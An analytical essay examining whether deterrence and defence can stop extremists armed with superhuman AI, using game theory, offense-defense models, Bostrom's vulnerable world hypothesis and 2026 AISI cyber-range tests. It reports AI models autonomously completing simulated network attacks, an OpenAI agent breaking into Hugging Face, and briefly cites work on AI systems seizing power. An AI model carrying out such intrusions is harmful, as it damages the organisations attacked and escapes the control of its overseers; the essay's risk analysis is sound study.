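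Trager and Zagorcheva disagree on all three points. They argue that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics to advance them, even if some members do not, and that deterrence requires only that costs and benefits influence the decision enough. A bomber may welcome death while the group's leaders still care about their political cause, so *C* in the formula can be negative for the bomber and large for the organisation. This distinction disappears if AI lets one person carry out an attack that used to require an organisation.

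They also point out that a large attack takes many people, some less committed than others. Financiers may have comfortable lives to protect, and state sponsors have territory to lose. Preparation also takes time. Mohamed Atta began planning and recruiting for the September 11 attacks in Hamburg as early as 1996, and he and his associates spent years arranging money, visas, accommodation and flying lessons. The threat of even a mild penalty can deter people at an early stage, because the plot may still come to nothing, and people who would die for a certain success may not begin an uncertain project.

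Superhuman AI would make extremist groups harder to deter. If it did the planning and managed the money, a group would need fewer reluctant helpers and might finish sooner, giving the police fewer chances to notice the project. Governments could still threaten the suppliers of computing power and materials, who usually have much more to lose than a martyr. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines needs less help from these suppliers, though it still needs materials for any physical attack.

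When threats to life and property fail, a state can sometimes threaten a group's political goals. In 2005 the United States listed 42 foreign terrorist organisations, and Trager and Zagorcheva thought the vast majority cared mainly about local conflicts. Such a group may stop working with a global network if the United States stays out of the local conflict in return. Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its political goals and could withdraw the concessions if it helped al-Qaida or the South-East Asian network Jemaah Islamiah. A concession works this way only if the state can take it back. Releasing prisoners, for example, may reduce a grievance but gives the state nothing to withdraw later.

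States can often damage an extremist group's cause without finding every member. They can aid the government the group is fighting, or restrict the group's travel and fundraising. Many groups also have known bases. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that strong commitment can make threats to the cause more effective, since people who care intensely about a goal are reluctant to put it at risk.

The article's example of a bargain that limits violence without ending it comes from the conflict between Israel and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. In 1996 an Israeli offensive drove 400,000 Lebanese from their homes and killed many civilians, including 102 sheltering in a United Nations compound, but it failed to break Hezbollah. The United States then brokered an agreement under which Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local allies would not attack Lebanese civilians.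 Both sides kept fighting in southern Lebanon, but each preferred these limits to unrestrained war. The agreement seemed to have held fairly well for nearly ten years when the article appeared, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war in the summer of 2006.

A decade of limited violence is an achievement, but it wouldn't be good enough if the next breakdown could kill millions. The bargain also depended on both sides being able to choose smaller attacks, as does a proposal by Trager and Zagorcheva for dealing with many groups at once. Suppose ten groups are active and the state can pursue only one. If all ten attack and the state picks one at random, each faces a *q* of 0.1, which is far too low to deter it in the example. If the state promises to concentrate on the most dangerous group, each has a reason to be a little less violent than the others. This could restrain groups that choose how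 many people to kill, but it would do little about a group that plans a single attack after which nobody could pursue it.

### Groups that want destruction

Deterrence depends less on how fanatical a group is than on whether it wants anything its enemies could grant or withhold. *Global Counterterrorism* recounts the sceptics' view that terrorists no longer want such things. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer thought the "new terrorism" appeared pointless because it led to no strategic goal, and Brian Michael Jenkins remembered earlier terrorists as worrying about losing their supporters. If most modern groups had no strategic goal and no such worry, their enemies would have little to deter them with.

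Trager and Zagorcheva think few extremist groups are impossible to deter. They agree that deterrence is impossible if a highly committed group's preferences are the exact opposite of a state's, because there is no outcome that both prefer to fighting. For the United States, they put only parts of the al-Qaida network in this category. But even al-Qaida had political aims, unlike the group in the scenario that wants mass death.

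Such a group may still seem deterred for a while, which Trager and Zagorcheva call "temporary deterrence". The group avoids small attacks because a response might destroy it before it is ready for a large one. This can give a state time to find the group, but it can also make the state complacent. Trager and Zagorcheva doubt that a group would wait very long, since it risks discovery the whole time. AI could reduce that risk by shortening the preparation.

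This makes peaceful years hard to interpret, because a group that is saving its strength carries out no attacks, just like a group that has given up. In the formula, a political group has a positive *C* that a threat can raise. The destructive group does not count death as a loss, so a threat puts only its chance to attack later at risk. Once it believes that one attack will achieve its goal, losing that chance no longer matters to it either. Denial remains possible, and good defences might also persuade a political group that violence will never win concessions.

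### The temptation to strike first

If punishment may not deter a group, a state could instead attack the group before it can act. Suppose that a strike would do the state 2 units of harm, counting money, lives and reputation, while an attack by the group would do it 100. If *p* is the chance that the group will attack, the expected harm from waiting is 100*p*, so the state does better by striking once *p* is above 2 percent.

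This assumes the strike always works. If it works half the time, the threshold rises to 4 percent, which is still very low. A state that follows this rule will strike many groups that would never have attacked. Among 1,000 groups that each have a 2 percent chance of attacking, about 20 would attack. If every strike works, the state loses 2,000 by striking all 1,000 groups and prevents losses of 2,000, so it breaks even, but about 980 of the groups would not have attacked. The calculation leaves out the harm to them and to the people around them, some of whom may then want revenge.

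The groups can make this calculation too. Suppose a political group faces the numbers used earlier, a gain of 3 from attacking and an even chance of a punishment worth −10. Attacking is worth 3 − 5 = −2, so the group would rather stay quiet. But if it expects the state to strike anyway with probability *r*, staying quiet is worth −10*r*, which is worse than attacking first once *r* is above 0.2.

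Suppose the state thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an attack, both sides know this, and neither acts. Then a rumour raises the state's estimate to 3 percent, which is above its threshold for striking. The group had been content to wait, but it realises that a strike is coming and now has a reason to attack at once. As in the earlier game with a shelter, each side's fear increases the other's, although neither wanted a fight.

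The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem during the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side feared what the other feared, even if both were rational and understood their predicament. The paper later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980).

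Schelling's two players could at least talk to each other, but a state cannot reassure an extremist group it has not discovered, and the group cannot prove that it is harmless without revealing where it is. An undiscovered group, however, has little reason to fear a strike. The danger is probably greatest for groups that the state has noticed but does not understand.

Waltz gives reasons to think that preventive strikes are less tempting than the simple calculation suggests. He thought Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981 made Arab states more determined to build nuclear weapons and more secretive about it. A state that wants to end a programme for good has to keep striking or occupy the country. This problem would be worse with an AI model, since other copies would survive a raid on one group's computers. But the raid might still remove the people and materials, which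 are harder to replace than the model.

A state is also less likely to strike if the target can hit back. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a raid would set off the attack it was meant to prevent. The expected loss from the raid rises from 2 to 32, so the state now strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 32 percent likely. This is Waltz's stabilising effect, and it makes a weak rumour much less likely to trigger a strike. But the group needs a weapon that would survive the raid, and it can also use that weapon to make demands.

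### Living off the threat

A group that wants money, territory or the release of its members may gain more by threatening an attack than by carrying it out. Suppose it demands 5 a year from the state. If the state believes that refusing would bring a 10 percent chance of losing 100 in an attack, it expects to lose 10 by refusing, so it does better to pay. The group prefers 5 a year to the −2 it expects from attacking. As with C's demands in the earlier game, neither side gains by changing its strategy while the state believes the threat.

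Waltz would probably be sceptical about the threat of blackmail, because he thought nuclear blackmail had worked only in special conditions, if at all. Truman may have got Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in 1946 because only the United States had the bomb. Eisenhower's threats over Korea in 1953 may have worked because the United States had already lost many soldiers there, which made it plausible that he would escalate. Otherwise the threat isn't credible, because carrying it out would bring disaster on the blackmailer. A group that embraces martyrdom partly avoids this problem, but it would still have to show that its weapon worked. The most convincing way to do so is to use it on a small scale, so even a peaceful bargain might begin with an attack.

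Collecting payment is risky as well. A group that wants to kill can stay anonymous, but an extortionist has to state its demands and receive something in return. Both give investigators a trail, so extortion raises *q* in the formula. This favours the state unless the group is beyond its reach.

Even a bargain that begins well would be hard to keep, because the group would still have the means to attack after the state had made concessions in return for a promise not to. A country can let inspectors count its warheads, but a group can hardly prove that it has deleted the last copy of an AI model or forgotten what it learned, so it could return the next year and demand more.

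Trager and Zagorcheva warn that any accommodation may encourage other groups to demand similar treatment. With broad access to superhuman AI, all of them would have the capability behind the threat. If ten groups each receive 5 a year, the state pays 50 a year. With twenty groups, it pays 100 a year, which equals the one-time loss from the attack.

The state also has a growing reason to break the deal. A raid has an expected loss of 32, which is more than one yearly payment of 5 but less than seven years of payments, which total 35. A government that looks far enough ahead would do better to risk the raid, or to spend the money on defences that would stop the threatened attack. The group can anticipate this, so it has a reason to demand more while it can, and the fear of a first strike returns.

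Extortionists would share the state's interest in preventing mass destruction, because a group that lives on yearly payments would lose its income if somebody else destroyed the people who pay. Such a group might therefore inform on more destructive ones. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that states can sometimes press local groups to do this. The information could be valuable, since extremists may hear about each other's plans before the police do. Informants would not help against a very small group that had told no one and needed only its own AI.

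## Does defence keep up when both sides have the same AI?

A group that wants destruction for its own sake does not fear punishment, so defenders have to make its attacks fail. Zuckerberg expects defenders' greater resources to be enough, but the same AI may help more with attacking than with defending.

### Equal tools, unequal jobs

Daly's objection that attackers choose when and what to attack applies even when both sides have the same tools. A group that wants to shut down a hospital can look at a thousand and attack the least protected one. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop because exploiting one existing weakness takes less planning than protecting everything, and because defence usually requires several organisations to cooperate and keep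 adapting. They add that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

Lohn collected nine arguments that favour attackers in computer networks and nine that favour defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers, decide how the network is laid out, can watch what happens inside it, and can prepare to keep working after a break-in. Attackers have less bureaucracy and can tolerate unreliable tools. A hacker whose program crashes can usually try again, but a hospital can't install a software fix that might switch off its ventilators. Lohn concluded that whether AI will favour attack or defence depends on too many things to have a single answer.

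Two of the arguments on Lohn's lists seem to conflict. One is that attackers need only one success, and the other is that they have to get through all the defences. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a hospital has a 10 percent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each one. The intruder's chance of completing the attack is 0.9³², or about 3 percent. But if the group tries the same attack at 20 similar hospitals, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 50 percent. So an extremist group that would accept any of the 20 as a victim is much harder to stop than a thief who wants the records of one particular hospital.

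### Attack gains first, then defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance in such a contest can change when both sides put more into it. Strategists had often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, it should need $6 million to overcome $2 million. But a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go round it, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles the protection. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap.

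One version of their simple invasion model has ten crossings, and the defender doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a crossing to get any troops through, and at most one unit of troops can usefully fit at each crossing. If each side has one unit, the defender puts a tenth at each crossing, while the attacker sends everything to one and gets 0.8 of a unit through. With three units each, the attacker gets 1.2 units through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every crossing, and the attacker gets nothing through because it still can't fit more than one unit at any of them.

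Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of software where both sides look for "zero days", flaws that the developers and users don't know about. When neither side makes much effort, they seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker can still use most of the flaws it finds. When both sides find nearly every flaw, the defender has repaired nearly all of them. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. An AI that makes flaws easier to find for both sides has the same effect as giving both a bigger budget.

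This pattern depends on two conditions in particular. A defender who fully covers a weak point has to win there, and the defender has to be able to cover every weak point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, since interceptors sometimes miss and can get in each other's way. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, and each side fires ten, one missile gets through on average. If each side fires a hundred, ten get through, so scaling up both sides helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of drones could favour either attack or defence, depending on whether defensive drones can fill the airspace around a target.

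### A system with 100 flaws

The software model is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *f*. The defender instantly repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which has a probability of *f*(1 − *f*). If one usable flaw is enough, the attacker succeeds with probability

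1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *f*))¹⁰⁰.

| Chance *f* that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Attacker's chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | about 63% |
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1 | about 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 10% |

The system is as safe when both sides find almost none of the flaws as when they find almost all of them, and it is less safe in between. If both sides improve from finding half the flaws to finding 90 percent, the defender is still almost certain to lose.

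Defenders of large systems must search even more thoroughly. With 10,000 flaws and an *f* of 0.999, the attacker has about ten usable flaws on average and is again almost certain to succeed.

The calculation gives the two sides equal skill and equal effort. Suppose instead that one complete search finds nine flaws in ten, and each further search finds nine in ten of those that remain. If the attacker runs one search and the defender runs three, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw the defender missed falls from near certainty to about 9 percent. Defenders with greater resources could therefore gain a lot by spending them on searching. After Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in the spring of 2026 that an AI did better at hacking the more computing it could use, Drew Breunig concluded that defenders have to spend more on discovering flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting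 them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). A bank may be able to spend that much, but a small water company probably can't, although it benefits whenever its software supplier does.

The example also assumes that the two searches are independent, but two copies of one model may overlook the same flaws. With an *f* of 0.9, the defender misses ten flaws on average. If the attacker's copy can find only one in a hundred of the flaws that the defender's copy misses, the attacker's chance is about 10 percent instead of nearly 100 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that overlap between the searches favours the defender, and they think searches by highly optimised tools might overlap more than searches by humans do. This is an argument for giving everyone the same model, although a determined group would have a reason to modify its copy or use a different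 model. The evidence on human searchers in 2019 also suggested little overlap. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find, and the best study at the time supported this without settling the question.

An attacker may also need more than one flaw. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz used four zero days in Windows. If the attacker in the example needs four usable flaws, its chance of success at an *f* of 0.99 drops from 63 percent to about 2 percent. At an *f* of 0.9 it is still about 98 percent. Several layers of defence therefore help most once defenders are finding nearly every flaw.

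### When repairs take time

The least realistic assumption is the instant repair, since testing and installation take time. Suppose that when the attacker arrives, a share *u* of the flaws that the defender has found are still open. The attacker's chance becomes

1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *f*(1 − *u*)))¹⁰⁰.

At an *f* of 0.999, leaving 1 percent of the known flaws unfixed raises the attacker's chance of getting in from about 10 percent to 67 percent. Leaving 10 percent unfixed makes success nearly certain. Even if both sides found every flaw, an attacker would almost always get into a system with 10 percent of them unfixed. Once AI is good at finding flaws, the outcome depends mainly on whether defenders can fix them before attackers use them.

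New software also brings new flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model leaves out. If a system gains 100 flaws a year and each one stays open for a month, about eight are open at any time. If AI helps the defender cut that month to a day, the chance that any flaw is open at a given moment falls to about one in four. Attackers also need time to turn a flaw into a working attack, but AI can speed that up too.

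The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives reasons to worry about the delay. Hackers connected to governments have used AI to analyse flaws that are already public, so announcing a repair can help them attack anyone who is slow to install it. AI tools also lack standard methods of quality assurance, which makes it hard for defenders in critical sectors to show that the tools are reliable enough to adopt. Attackers don't have to show this. The report describes the balance between attack and defence as "critical but dynamic" and predicts that it will depend partly on choices about access, research funding and standards.

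### Hacking, disease and physical attack

Biological and physical attacks differ from hacking in ways that may matter more than how clever either side's AI is. The table compares a typical case of each.

| | Hacking | Biological attack | Physical attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How quickly can defenders repair the weakness? | Hours to months for software, often years for old equipment | Usually months or longer for a new vaccine or drug | Days to years, depending on what they have to build |
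| What does protection cost? | A lot for the first copy of a repair, little for each further copy | Something for every person or building | Something for every site |
| Does the harm spread by itself? | Sometimes, between connected machines | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Usually not |
| Can society recover? | Usually, if it has backups and can work by hand for a while | Not from the deaths, and perhaps not at all in the worst case | Usually, though not from the deaths |

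Biology looks worse than hacking in every row, but protection against contagion has the advantage that it doesn't have to be complete. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner indoor air and other precautions bring this down to 0.9, each initial case leads to about ten cases in total and the outbreak dies out. If they only bring it down to 1.5, the outbreak keeps growing until something else stops it. In this example, defenders therefore have to prevent a little over two thirds of infections, whereas the defenders of the software system had to find far more than 99 percent of the flaws.

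Bengio and colleagues list several measures of this kind, including reducing indoor transmission, developing medicines that work against many viruses, and widening surveillance for new diseases. They also include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would deny an attacker some of the materials. Most of these measures can be in place before anyone knows which disease to expect, and AI could help develop the medicines. But people still have to manufacture the medicines and improve buildings one by one, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result does not show that defence would eventually catch up there.

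A physical attack usually stays where it happens, which limits its harm. But protecting one site does little to protect others, and there are too many railway stations and markets to guard them all well. A society can survive repeated attacks, though with terrible losses, so physical attack is the least likely of the three to cause a collapse unless the group obtains weapons on the scale of a state's.

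Barten and Martin (2025) make a similar comparison in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They think that biology strongly favours attack, that hacking moderately favours it, and that physical defence depends on the context. They call these ratings speculative, and Barten has acknowledged that AI helped write parts of the post. The post is about AI systems that try to seize power rather than extremists, but some of its reasoning applies to both.

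Barten and Martin's main point is what they call the "single domain theorem", the idea that an attacker who can win everything in one field doesn't need the others. Hacking, disease and physical force are alternatives, so an attacker can choose whichever is least well defended. If defenders stop 99.9 percent of catastrophic hacking attempts, 99 percent of physical ones and half of biological ones, a group that can attempt any of them will choose biology and succeed half the time. People often imagine defences as layers instead, where an attack has to get past every one. Three layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks let only one in a thousand through, if they fail independently. The theorem is close to a definition, so its importance depends on whether there is a field in which an attacker can win everything. Barten and Martin think an extremely deadly disease might plausibly qualify.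 If it does, excellent computer security would mostly lead a group that wants mass death to choose a different weapon.

Barten and Martin also point out that the law restrains defenders and not attackers. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but may have few legal options on anyone else's. The police generally have to wait until somebody breaks the law, and their authority ends at the border. An army that acts abroad may start a war. An attacker needs no permission and can use stolen money and computers. Legitimate money, public trust and help from the authorities give defenders considerable advantages, and Barten and Martin don't claim to know which side gains more overall. Some of the legal limits could change, but others protect everyone else from the defenders, who could do a lot of damage themselves.

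### What the 2026 tests measured

Tests give a rough idea of *f* for the 100-flaw example. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI system in a competition run by DARPA, an American military research agency, found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. If both sides searched independently at that rate, the attacker would find about 18 flaws that the defender had missed, and would almost certainly succeed. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than ordinary ones, and AI has improved since the competition, so the 77 percent figure doesn't show how well today's best systems would do. But it suggests that AI has recently been in the dangerous middle of the table rather than near the safe end.

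Finding a flaw is only the start of an attack, so AISI built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which an AI has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

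A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. In February, AISI had estimated from separate tests of shorter tasks that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Both new models did better than the February trend predicted.

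These results are better evidence about attack than about the balance between attack and defence, because the models started with access to the network and nobody was defending it. Setting off alarms had no consequences, so the models did not face the small chance of discovery at each step that did so much to protect the hospital in the earlier example. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The later OpenAI models that broke into Zero Energy, AISI's better-secured network, have removed part of that doubt, though security staff who respond in real time could still make a difference. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. That changed in July, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face.

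There is less evidence on the defenders' side. AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't test what would happen if violent groups had broad access, because companies still controlled access to the strongest capabilities when AISI wrote in May. AISI expected that access might spread over time.

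In Zuckerberg's example, Hugging Face made its repairs with open models, which can be especially useful in an emergency. Defenders, like attackers, have to search for flaws and test whether they can be exploited, so a model may refuse to help them. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly strict safeguards can hamper defenders in this way. A company can avoid such refusals by running an open model on its own machines, but an attacker can do the same unobserved. Hugging Face also had staff who work with AI models every day, and it made the repairs after the intruder was inside. The case is therefore good evidence that open models can help a skilled victim recover, but much weaker evidence that they would keep an intruder out of a rural clinic.

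### Reaching the balance in time

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is encouraging for the long run, but their model has only one round, so it cannot represent how long anything takes. They suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, though they had not explored this in depth. They also call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. Larger efforts on both sides could help attackers at first, while more overlap between searches helps defenders.

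In the 100-flaw example, a world that goes from an *f* of 0.01 to 0.999 has to pass through 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If AI improves quickly, the bad period might last only a year or two. Giving defenders the new tools first could shorten it, because a defender at 0.99 has only about a 1 percent chance of losing to an attacker who is still at 0.01. But faster AI progress doesn't necessarily mean faster repairs. Suppose a water company needs two years to replace its old control equipment. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold in that time. AISI warns against treating its trend as a forecast, but even doubling every eight months would mean eightfold growth, and attackers would have much more capable AI by the end of the work than the company had planned for.

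Optimists have a good answer for software, which is to remove all the flaws with the verified code that Zuckerberg hopes for. A mathematical proof that a program cannot do certain harmful things holds however clever the attacker is, so the contest between two searchers no longer matters for anything the proof covers. Partial success would help too. If proofs eliminated 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker's chance would be *f*(1 − *f*), which is 25 percent at an *f* of 0.5, 9 percent at 0.9 and 1 percent at 0.99. The middle of the table would become much less dangerous. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts a lot of work, but superhuman AI would be well suited to writing them. Bengio and colleagues mention a related proposal to have AI rewrite large amounts of code to make it more secure.

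A proof covers only what somebody thought to specify, though. It can show that a program gives patients' records only to people with the right password, but an employee may still give the password to a persuasive stranger, and this scenario includes superhuman persuasion. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. The water company still has to install the new code on its old equipment or replace the equipment. Barten and Martin list large-scale use of such proofs among the main uncertainties about computer defence. Verified code could plausibly bring most hacking under control in the long run, but it would offer little protection in the years before it was installed and no direct protection against a contagious disease.

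How much those years matter depends on whether society can recover from the attacks that happen in them. A wave of hacking that closed hospitals for a week would be a disaster, but the hospitals would survive and have a strong reason to repair their systems. The defenders could lose many times and still end up in the safe part of the table. If a disease killed a large part of the population, the survivors might never be able to build the defences that would have worked. Wroe's worry that the damage along the way could prevent an equilibrium is therefore most serious for biology, where preparation is slowest and early failures could be the largest.

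The AI researcher Seth Herd raised a further doubt in a comment on Barten and Martin's post. He thinks defences like theirs would work against roughly human-level AI but not against AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level, so the defences would add only months or years of safety. His argument applies less directly when the defenders also have superhuman AI. They could prepare for attacks that no human would think of, if they asked the AI early enough and could build what it recommended before a group with the same AI was ready to attack.

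## How rarely would deterrence and defence have to fail?

Deterrence and defence might have to fail much less often against extremists with superhuman AI than against ordinary criminals. A city can live with a police force that prevents only 99 percent of bank robberies. But if a successful attack could kill a large part of humanity, one success in a hundred attempts may be too many, and a threat that deters nearly everyone may still leave enough people willing to attempt one.

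### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (technologies that do good), and the rest have been shades of grey (those that do some harm or are mixed blessings). A black ball, which nobody has drawn yet, would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put balls back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

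To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

Szilard would then have had no good options. He couldn't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A ban on nuclear research would have left dismissed physicists wondering what the government was hiding, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. After losing a few cities, governments might have tried to confiscate the world's glass. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and the authorities enforce the ban with informers, raids and executions on the spot.

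Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation would be extremely likely to be devastated unless the world had far stronger preventive policing and global governance than it has now. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

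A weapon could destroy civilisation without being as easy to make as the glass bomb. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in that world. But if the same five people could spend the year making a disease that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. An AI that gives expert advice could matter a great deal, since it might turn five untrained people into a semi-skilled team.

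### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom calls actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". C, who wanted everyone dead in the three-player game, is an extreme example. Others might act out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is in this group and cannot be deterred, even by the certainty of being caught. One in a million of 8.3 billion people is 8,300. This rate is a guess, but even if it were ten times too high, there would be 830 such people.

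Changing half of these people's minds would reduce the risk by much less than half. Suppose that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is unknown, and is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on. There are about 13 such doublings between 1 and 8,300. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed is between about 4,150 and 8,300, so it removes about one thirteenth of the risk, or 8 percent. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to estimate a reduction of 5 or 10 percent.

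The estimate applies when almost anyone can use the weapon. Bostrom thinks that at first, only specialists in a particular kind of laboratory might be able to use a new technology. Screening a few thousand specialists could then reduce the risk considerably and give society a few years to prepare. Broad access to an AI that could replace the specialists would shorten this period.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

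Suppose there are *N* groups and each has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one group does not cause one in a year is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them does over *T* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* × *T* times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*).

The table shows the result for 100 groups.

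| Each group's yearly chance *p* | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

With a *p* of 0.1 percent, a single group would take a thousand years on average to cause a catastrophe, and observers would probably think it harmless. A hundred such groups would take about ten years. To keep the risk from all hundred below 1 percent over a century, each group's *p* has to be about one in a million. Bostrom observes in a note that as more actors can each do something independently, the chance that at least one will do it approaches certainty.

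Reducing the number of groups helps most when the risk is low. At a *p* of 0.1 percent, going from 100 groups to 50 cuts the risk in the first year almost in half, from 9.5 to 4.9 percent. The risk over fifty years falls only from 99 to 92 percent, because even 50 groups have many chances to succeed in that time.

Counting attempts is more useful to defenders than counting groups. Suppose there is one serious attempt a year worldwide, and any that gets through causes a catastrophe.

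| Share of attempts that defenders stop | Chance of a catastrophe in 100 years |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 1.0% |

If there is one serious attempt a year, defenders have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts to keep the risk that any succeeds over a century to about 1 percent. Four independent layers of defence that each stop 90 percent would achieve this, but layers that share a weakness would stop fewer attempts. If deterrence through threats or bargains reduces serious attempts to one a decade, stopping 99.9 percent is enough. But if broad access to AI raises the number to ten a year, defenders have to stop 99.999 percent.

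### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same arithmetic to ask why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. He wondered whether they might destroy themselves with biotechnology before they could settle other planets. His model has two variables. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that have the means to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance per year that any one of them uses it. The chance that civilisation is still there after *y* years is

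(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

For small values of *P*, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 0.7/(*EP*) years. Sotos put *E* at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median survival time of at least 1,000 years then requires each leader's *P* to be no more than 0.035 percent a year.

He thinks biotechnology could make *E* much larger. To estimate roughly how much, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published over eight years. He found more than 1.5 million authors' names, about 180,000 of which appeared on at least five articles. He therefore thinks it reasonable that a few new inventions could raise *E* to 10,000. If each of these people had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time would be about 700 years, but the risk of civilisation ending would reach 1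 percent after ten years. He also imagines a million hospital workers who design viruses to treat cancer. To keep the risk over ten years to 1 percent, each worker's *P* would have to be below one in a billion, which he thinks human nature may not allow.

These results are for a constant *E*. If *E* grows by 2 percent a year, Sotos's formula gives about 135 years instead of 700.

The estimate of *E* is the weakest part of the model. Someone who has written five articles on genetics couldn't necessarily end civilisation, and Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms. The technique that would let them do it is also hypothetical, and he chose the one in ten million figure for illustration. With a superhuman AI, though, people might not need to be scientists, so counting scientists could also make *E* too low. They would still need materials and a way of delivering the weapon, and Sotos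 includes only people who could manage every step.

Sotos argues that inventing a defence may not bring *E* back to zero, because there may be many possible attacks, each of which needs its own defence. If there were a million attacks and each defence took a year to develop, civilisation could be at risk for a million years. Developing a vaccine is also not enough, since people have to detect the attack, then make and distribute billions of doses before the disease spreads too far. His argument about time is strong for vaccines against one disease, but much weaker for cleaner indoor air and medicines that work against many viruses.

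### What the simple formula leaves out

Real groups copy one another and often depend on the same discoveries, so their chances are not independent. This can lower or raise the risk. Suppose all 100 groups need the same breakthrough and will either all succeed in a given year or all fail. With a *p* of 0.1 percent, the risk over fifty years is about 5 percent, compared with 99 percent if the groups were independent. But a successful attack may inspire other groups, which raises their *p*. However the groups are connected, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed *N* × *T* × *p*. If *p* is one in a million after allowing for imitation, the risk from 100 groups over a century is therefore at most 1 percent.

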